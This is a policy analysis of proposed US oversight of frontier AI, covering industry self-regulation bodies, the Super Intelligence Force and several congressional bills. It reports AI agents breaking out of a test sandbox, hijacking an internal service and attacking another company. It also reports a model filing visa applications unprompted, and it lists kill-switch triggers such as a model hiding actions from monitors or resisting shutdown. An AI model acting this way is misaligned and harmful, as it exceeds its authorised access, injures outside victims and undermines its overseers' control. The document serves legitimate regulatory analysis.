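Voluntary promises can be a useful first step, and the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn them into law. The danger is that nobody will do so. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns that the country could end up with a decade of commitments and no enforceable accountability.

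### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that follows up on the accord. He ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he has experience of supervising FINRA. The three vice chairs are Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary; Scott Kupor, who became the government's head of personnel in 2025; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC that year.

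The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The members also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects, including "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules.

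Michael is to build a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). This could become the most useful part of the arrangement. But a company that misjudges a warning sign, as OpenAI did in June, may not report it. The system therefore needs a clear list of events that companies must report, however they interpret them.

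After learning that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications to the State Department, the task force's leaders told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They seem to have little power to enforce this, because a president can create a task force but only an act of Congress can give it the power to fine private companies. The News International notes that the accord is also unclear about what happens to a company that ignores it.

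Some of the members' own agencies do have powers. The FTC, for instance, could perhaps treat a broken promise about audits as deception. That would give the accord some unintended legal force, but it would also give companies a reason to promise as little as possible in the plans they announce by 31 December.

### Why use a private body at all?

The best argument for an industry-funded body is that it could pay enough to hire good AI engineers. Thomas estimates that each one costs roughly $1 million a year. At that price, CAISI's entire budget for this year would hire about 15 people and leave nothing for computers. Congress could in theory let a federal agency pay such salaries, but Thomas points out that Congress doesn't write laws like that for civil servants, while it has repeatedly set up private bodies that can pay market salaries.

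Thomas would raise the money through a charge on companies that supply computing power, which would pass it on to their customers. The advantages over billing each developer are that no single developer could threaten to withhold its share and that the charge would also cover foreign models running on American computers. Even a 0.1% charge on $100 billion of computing would raise $100 million a year, more than six times CAISI's funding.

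Speed is another advantage. Federal rules often take years, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports the idea mainly because frontier AI moves much faster than that. Engineers who build sandboxes could write a decent minimum standard for hacking tests in weeks. But the industry also has some reason to delay, since companies avoid compliance costs until a rule exists. Thomas would therefore let the supervising agency set a deadline and write the rule itself if the industry's version was late or inadequate.

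He also expects rivals to hold each other to the rules, because enforcing any given rule will always benefit some company. This seems too optimistic for containment. All the leading developers run dangerous tests, several have had break-ins, and each might prefer lenient inspections for everyone to strict ones that it would also face.

### Who pays the inspector?

Senator Elizabeth Warren has long complained that FINRA favors the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, who once ran its enforcement department, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. Kahn also cites SLCG, a consulting firm that looked at FINRA's power to label risky brokerages as "restricted". FINRA labelled none in the first year, while SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to deserve the label. SLCG isn't neutral, since it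 works for law firms in securities disputes, but it is still striking that FINRA didn't restrict a single brokerage that year.

An industry-funded body can also fail because its authority is too narrow. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm but missed the largest Ponzi scheme in history, partly because he ran it through an advisory business outside their authority. A body that examined only the models a developer planned to sell could miss a dangerous prototype in the same way. Government supervision can fail too, since the SEC had authority over Madoff's advisory business and also missed the fraud.

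Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, who are former officials and policy specialists, discuss the conflict of interest in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. They compare an industry-funded tester to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They doubt that a majority of public governors is enough protection, because those governors can acquire conflicts of their own over time.

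They propose splitting the work. People with no industry money would define "safe" and "tested", companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of serving the public would run the tests. This protects against industry influence better than rules about board seats do, though Congress or charities would probably have to fund the people who write the definitions. It also gives up some of the speed that makes a private body attractive, because the engineers who know most about sandboxes would no longer write the rules.

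Several of the group's other proposals would suit the problem of escapes very well:

- Developers would sign agreements lasting several years that tie their funding to access, including access to models they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either one.
- The body would certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring rather than a single test result, which goes out of date when the model changes.
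- It would decide in advance what to publish, what to tell only the developer and what to classify.
- Allied governments would have seats, which would help when an agent attacks a victim abroad.

The classification rule matters because the body would have early access to every leading developer's models. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this access would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. An agent that escaped from one company's test might also use the body's credentials, so the body would need better containment than the companies it inspects.

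Thomas keeps more of FINRA's structure. He would give independent governors a majority of two or three seats, but each new independent governor would need the support of most of the industry governors, because he wants governors whom the industry respects. That requirement would also let the industry block anyone likely to be tough on it, so a law that used his design should probably leave the requirement out.

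The accord has a simpler version of the problem, because each company chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor who fails a sandbox may not get next year's contract. American accountants faced similar pressure until the Enron scandal. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies and making an independent committee of each company's board responsible for hiring the auditor. The AI companies have promised a board committee, but nobody will inspect the auditors. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent auditing and standard-setting to a regulator under White House control. Someone would still have to check that the auditors are independent, and some proposals would have the government license them as independent verification organisations.

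### How much power can Congress give a private body?

The Constitution limits Congress's power to let private parties regulate other people. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, it upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a federal commission approved or changed them. Under the resulting rule, which lawyers call the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help to regulate, but a government agency has to stay in charge.

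Horse racing has tested this rule more than any other industry. Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority in 2020 to write and enforce rules on doping and track safety under the FTC. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck the law down because the FTC could reject the authority's rules but not change them. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks. In 2024 the same court accepted the authority's rule-making but objected to its enforcement powers, because it could investigate and punish people without enough FTC control. Two other appeals courts upheld the law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider the cases, after it upheld a telephone subsidy program in which a private company advises the federal agency that makes the decisions.

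FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm in Utah, through a fast procedure in which the SEC would review the expulsion only after it took effect. In November 2024 an appeals court in Washington blocked the expulsion until the SEC could review it, because otherwise the firm would probably have gone out of business before the review. The court allowed the rest of FINRA's procedure to continue.

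The Alpine case matters for AI because the power to stop a test at once is the one that would have helped Hugging Face most. A private body that ordered a stop on its own would invite the same objection. A court might uphold the order, since a developer can restart a test the next week, whereas an expelled broker may never reopen. But the body would be on much safer legal ground if it sent its request to an on-call government official who could approve it within minutes. The official would then be giving the order, and the company could contest it afterwards.

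A private board would also be a weak way to keep AI regulation away from the president, which is the main reason some people want one. The courts require the supervising agency to be able to change the board's rules and overturn its punishments, and the president now controls that agency. The board could still hire its own experts and publish its findings, which has some value, but it could not hold out for long against a White House that wanted weaker rules.

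### What a statute would add

Without a statute, a private body would have only the powers its members gave it by contract. The table compares this arrangement with the accord and with a FINRA-style body created by Congress.

| Power | The accord and the Super Intelligence Force | Private body without a statute | Private body with a statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be informed | Voluntary reports, once the system exists | From members, by contract | From every frontier developer |
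| Test | Auditors whom the companies choose | Models and sandboxes that members offer | Yes, if the law covers internal models |
| Order a stop | No | Only if the contract allows it | Yes, with quick approval from the supervising agency |
| Investigate | No power to compel | Members' records, by contract | Members' records and staff |
| Penalise | No | Can expel a member or claim under the contract | Fines and suspension, subject to agency review |

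Even a statute would leave a gap in the body's power to investigate if Congress copied FINRA exactly. FINRA can demand records from its members and their staff, but it has no general power to subpoena outsiders. An AI body would also need to question testing firms and data centre owners, or ask the supervising agency to do it.

Brokers fear expulsion from FINRA because they cannot legally trade for the public without belonging to it. If the law only stopped non-members from selling AI models, an expelled developer could still train them and run hacking tests inside the company. To prevent that, the law would have to make membership a condition of training or running a frontier model, which is much closer to the licensing that the Trump administration says it opposes.

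Thomas suggests that the president could start before Congress acts, by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that protects them from antitrust claims. The government could then buy AI only from companies that followed the body's standards. The antitrust protection would be useful because it would let competitors compare sandbox failures in detail. Federal contracts are weaker leverage, since Anthropic has kept growing without them. A multiyear contract that let inspectors see internal models, as Nguyen and colleagues propose, would probably do more, because a developer that locked the inspectors out after a bad finding could at least be sued for breach of contract.

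## What powers would the bills before Congress create?

Members of Congress have proposed laws that would give a federal department most of the five oversight powers, including the power to order a private developer to shut down a model. If the SAFE AI Act had been fully in force, the government would have tested OpenAI's research prototype before the company used it internally. But none of the proposals would have let officials stop the July attack while it was happening, because not even OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A new law could have done more good in the weeks before the attack, when OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs that no federal law required the company to report.

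Three of the proposals share a basic design, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange for advanced models to be evaluated, and the government could block dangerous ones. The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower and would put the Department of Homeland Security in charge.

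### A kill switch at Homeland Security

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, the last day of an attack that nobody in Congress yet knew about, which may explain why the bill fits the attack so badly.

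The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at market prices for cloud computing. It applies to companies that sell access to such systems and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would have to issue a rule requiring these companies to be able to cut off users and shut their systems down. The bill would not require anyone to test the models.

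The department could order a shutdown or a milder measure after any of four kinds of incident:

1. A system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. A system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. A system hides a capability, an intention or an action from the mechanisms that monitor it or shut it down.
4. A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

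This list is much broader than the ones in the state laws, because two of the four kinds of incident, as well as interference with a shutdown, involve a model that misbehaves without necessarily hurting anyone. But no incident counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, which is roughly what OpenAI was doing.

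A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Breaking an order could cost it up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

### FRONTIER and the private verifiers

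Trahan and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft, in June and introduced its core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan's November revision turns the bill into a federal minimum and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that builds its own successors. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. The figures below come from the July version.

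That version creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as California's. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to judge how well a developer controls catastrophic risk.

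An IVO would judge whether a developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, while an ordinary auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework. It could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce secretary.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an IVO seeking a licence to show that it is independent of the AI industry and to explain its methods and its staff's qualifications. The IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

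Fathom, the organisation that developed the IVO idea, argues that competing verifiers would improve their methods as the science advances. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, likes the bill because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. Both have a point that standards could then adapt more quickly. But developers would hire their own verifiers, creating the same conflict of interest that auditors face under the White House accord. The threat of losing a licence helps only if somebody discovers that a verifier was too lenient. Letting the Under Secretary assign verifiers to companies would remove much of the conflict of interest.

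Under the July text, IVOs would accept a model's safeguards if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, even if the developer had skipped a worthwhile precaution. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the model would pass easily, even if a $10 million sandbox would have removed most of the danger. Under a better test, IVOs would check whether each further precaution is worth its cost. The Under Secretary could partly fix this by rule, since the bill lets that official set minimum requirements for the frameworks and the assessments.

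The Commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The threshold for a catastrophe is about the same as in California's law. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A developer that broke an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. Most other violations would carry fines of up to $1 million per day.

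The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules, and developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks.

### Licences and resident evaluators

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill relies on IVOs. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, in which developers need approval before they release an advanced model. They say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, similarly calls the administration's steps since April a de facto licensing regime.

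Under the SAFE AI Act, by contrast, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce secretary could block a release. CAISI, the department's existing testing unit, could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. They consider this the strongest of the three Commerce bills.

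"No industry gets to police itself," Rep. Sara Jacobs said in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The announcement promises mandatory incident reports, civil penalties and due process, but does not state the size of the fines or how a company would appeal.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This could matter a good deal to a victim like Hugging Face, because the main federal hacking law would require it to prove that somebody intended the break-in.

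The table compares the four proposals. A dash marks a point that Transformer's summary of the MONITOR Act leaves out.

| Power | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act (July version) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be informed | Incidents outside testing, within 15 days | Critical safety incidents, and catastrophic risks including those from internal use | — | Incident reports, plus evaluators inside companies |
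| Test | No | IVOs assess the largest developers | IVOs | Government evaluators, before internal use or release |
| Order a stop | After an incident outside testing | For imminent catastrophic risk, including from internal use | By refusing to approve a release | By blocking a release, or by emergency order |
| Investigate | Subpoenas and inspections | Mainly through IVOs' access to records | — | Through evaluators inside companies |
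| Penalise | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million per violation per day | — | Civil penalties, plus liability to victims |

### Would anyone have tested the prototype first?

Only the SAFE AI Act would clearly have required a test before OpenAI used the prototype internally. The evaluators would still have needed to check the sandbox first, or the agents could have escaped during the government's test.

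Approval under the MONITOR Act comes before release, so it would probably not have covered a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have had to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, and its IVO could have asked about the prototype, but nobody would have had to test the prototype before OpenAI used it internally.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act also says too little about containment. A developer's framework would have to explain how the developer protects its model weights from theft, but not how it keeps its agents from attacking other companies. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, noticed this after the Hugging Face incident and pushed to add language on containment. Adding it would be one of the most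 useful changes Congress could make to the bill.

The threshold also needs fixing, because the July version lets the Under Secretary raise the figure of 10^26 operations but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power, so a model that can break into companies could eventually fall below the threshold, and the regulator would have no authority to bring it back under the rules.

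### Would OpenAI have had to report the escape?

Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would very likely have had to report the incident. The July version copies the states' definition of a critical safety incident but drops the requirement of injury when a developer loses control of a model or its weights are stolen. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, notes that three of the four triggers require no harm and that developers would have 72 hours to report. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but agents that reach the internet and steal from another company ought to qualify.

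If the 72 hours had started when OpenAI identified its agents, its report would have been due by 23 July, two days after the company told the public. The report would have been much more useful if the hijacking of the internal service also counted as a loss of control. OpenAI's staff discovered the hijacking on 5 July, so the report would have been due by 8 July, the day the agents reached the internet.

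A short deadline would also have applied when OpenAI learned that its agents had taken over a German website. Executives reportedly kept the takeover quiet for weeks (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report because the attack began in a structured test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", which the agents had left. But the bill's exclusion for red-teaming also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, so a judge might well accept OpenAI's reading.

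The bill's revenue test is also a problem. Read literally, it requires a company to have earned $500 million in the previous year from the system in question, and a prototype with no customers has no revenue. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale this summer, had none in 2025. A court would probably consider the company's total AI revenue, and the department could settle the question by rule because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems. The department can't change the definition of an incident, however, so only Congress could remove the exclusion for testing.

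### Could a shutdown order have come in time?

A government has to know which company to send an order to, and in July nobody knew which company that was until a week after the attack ended.

An agency with a list of the leading developers could have responded to Hugging Face's report by asking each one to search its records for the stolen login credentials, which is how the two companies eventually confirmed the connection. This might have identified OpenAI some days earlier, which would matter a lot in an ongoing attack.

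The better opportunity to intervene was between 5 July, when OpenAI took the hijacked service offline, and 7 July, when it resumed hacking tests. Even without the AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing, the department could not have used the Act then without first finding that an incident "has occurred", because a credible risk of one is not enough.

The FRONTIER Act allows orders against an impending danger only if that danger is a catastrophe. On 5 July, it would have been hard to argue that agents in OpenAI's own network were about to kill 50 people or do a billion dollars of damage. The SAFE draft's emergency power covers models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", which sounds like an easier test to meet. An evaluator at OpenAI might also have learned of the hijacked service without waiting for a report.

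The bills tend to treat stopping a model as one kind of decision, although a mistake can do far more harm in some cases than in others. Withdrawing a product that millions of people use should require strong evidence. Delaying one hacking test for three days so that somebody can check the network could reasonably require much less, because the delay does the developer very little harm.

### Homeland Security or Commerce?

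CISA is used to emergencies, and it will receive victims' reports once its long-delayed rule on critical infrastructure is final. If developers reported to it as well, it would hear from both the developer and the victims of an attack like July's. But CISA doesn't test frontier models, and it lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, it would have to consult Commerce and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order, partly to draw on expertise it lacks.

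The Commerce Department already has CAISI's testers and the export-control officials who took Anthropic's models offline in June. But it also promotes American business, which conflicts with regulating AI companies. A similar conflict led Congress to split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The June order shows that Commerce can be harsh as well as lenient. A department that cares about an industry's success may also be tempted to pick which companies succeed, so favouritism is at least as serious a worry as leniency.

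The July version of the FRONTIER Act makes this somewhat worse, because the Commerce secretary alone would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security. The Senate confirms the official who runs export controls, and it could easily confirm the under secretary too. Senators could then ask the nominee at a public hearing what they would do about a favoured company, though this would not make the regulator independent.

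### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for an independent commission

Congress's standard answer to this problem used to be a commission whose members the president could not easily dismiss. The Supreme Court approved that design in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). For about 90 years afterwards, a president needed a reason such as neglect of duty to remove an FTC commissioner.

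In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming any such reason. Slaughter sued, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court sided with the president. The court had suggested in 2025 that the Federal Reserve is a special case because of its unusual structure and history. An AI commission that issued orders and fines would be much more like the FTC than the Federal Reserve.

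Congress can still create an AI commission, but it can no longer count on fixed terms to protect the members from dismissal. The president could immediately fire a commissioner who voted to stop a test at a company the president liked.

This weakens the case for a commission but does not eliminate it. A separate body would still have no duty to promote AI companies. Congress could also require it to publish its reasons and fund it through fees, making it harder for officials to hide a bad test result. Publicly dismissing a commissioner is also politically damaging, while a Commerce secretary can overrule an under secretary without anyone noticing.

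Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opt in would receive incident reports and could sue developers for penalties. They could not issue emergency orders, but because no president can dismiss them, they could sue a developer even if a friendly administration had decided to leave it alone.

### Objections to the new powers

Officials have already shown that they can force a model offline without a kill switch law, and very few rules limit that power. A kill switch law would set rules for using it. Many people's first worry is that a government would use a kill switch against companies it dislikes. That worry is reasonable given the administration's quarrel with Anthropic before the June order, but the risk exists without a law too.

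On this point the FRONTIER Act is clearly better than the AI Kill Switch Act. Its orders would expire, and the secretary would have to prove the case for them. They would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That rule could prevent a repeat of June, though officials might get around it by citing a different danger, such as foreign spies. Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act would have no expiry date, and the first appeal would go to the department that issued the order.

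Companies also fear delay. An industry critic in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime". Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, could hold up products for months if the regulator had too few staff, so any licensing law should give the regulator a firm deadline. Delay is a weaker objection to the measures that would help most with escapes, because checking a sandbox's network settings or writing a first incident report should take hours.

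Chinese competition is a serious objection to some of the proposals. If CAISI limited how fast American models could improve, Chinese developers would face no such limit, and several already publish the weights of models that are not far behind. But the SAFE draft would allow such limits without requiring them, so CAISI could wait for an agreement with China or for evidence of extreme danger. The objection is much weaker against incident reports or a shutdown capability, which OpenAI and Anthropic have already promised in the Paris Call.

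Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE draft's biggest problem is its timeline. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the rest would wait 18 months. If the president signed the bill in July 2027, the evaluators would start work in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. Congress could make developers report escapes and keep complete logs within weeks, since the government doesn't need 18 months to set up a way to receive reports. Congress could phase in the testing later, because the government needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, especially when CAISI is so small.

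### Prospects in the next Congress

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says he wants his bill to pass this year, but very little time remains.

A shutdown power has unusually broad support. In October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, said that he favoured a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, planned his own kill switch bill in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*), though there was no timetable for a vote at the time. Guthrie will lose his chair when Democrats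 take over the House in January, but a Democratic chair is unlikely to be less interested in regulating AI.

State law will probably be the hardest issue. The three Commerce bills would leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. But *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes Senate talks in September on a bill that would impose a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models while overriding state AI laws. Republicans may insist on a similar trade. If Democrats accept it, the state laws should stay in force until the federal duties begin. Otherwise a developer could go a year or more without having to report an escape to anyone.

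The companies are lobbying for their own versions. A draft that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. This criticism is somewhat awkward for Anthropic, which has called for a statutory power to block unsafe models.

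Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both chambers, so a new law will almost certainly need Republican votes and the president's signature. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor and the MONITOR Act has none. President Trump's June order disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, so it is hard to imagine him signing a bill that requires it. A narrower law that requires incident reports and creates an emergency power to stop a model has a better chance. If Congress builds it on the AI Kill Switch Act, it will have to delete the exclusion for structured testing, which would have kept the act from covering this escape and could keep the new law from covering the next one.
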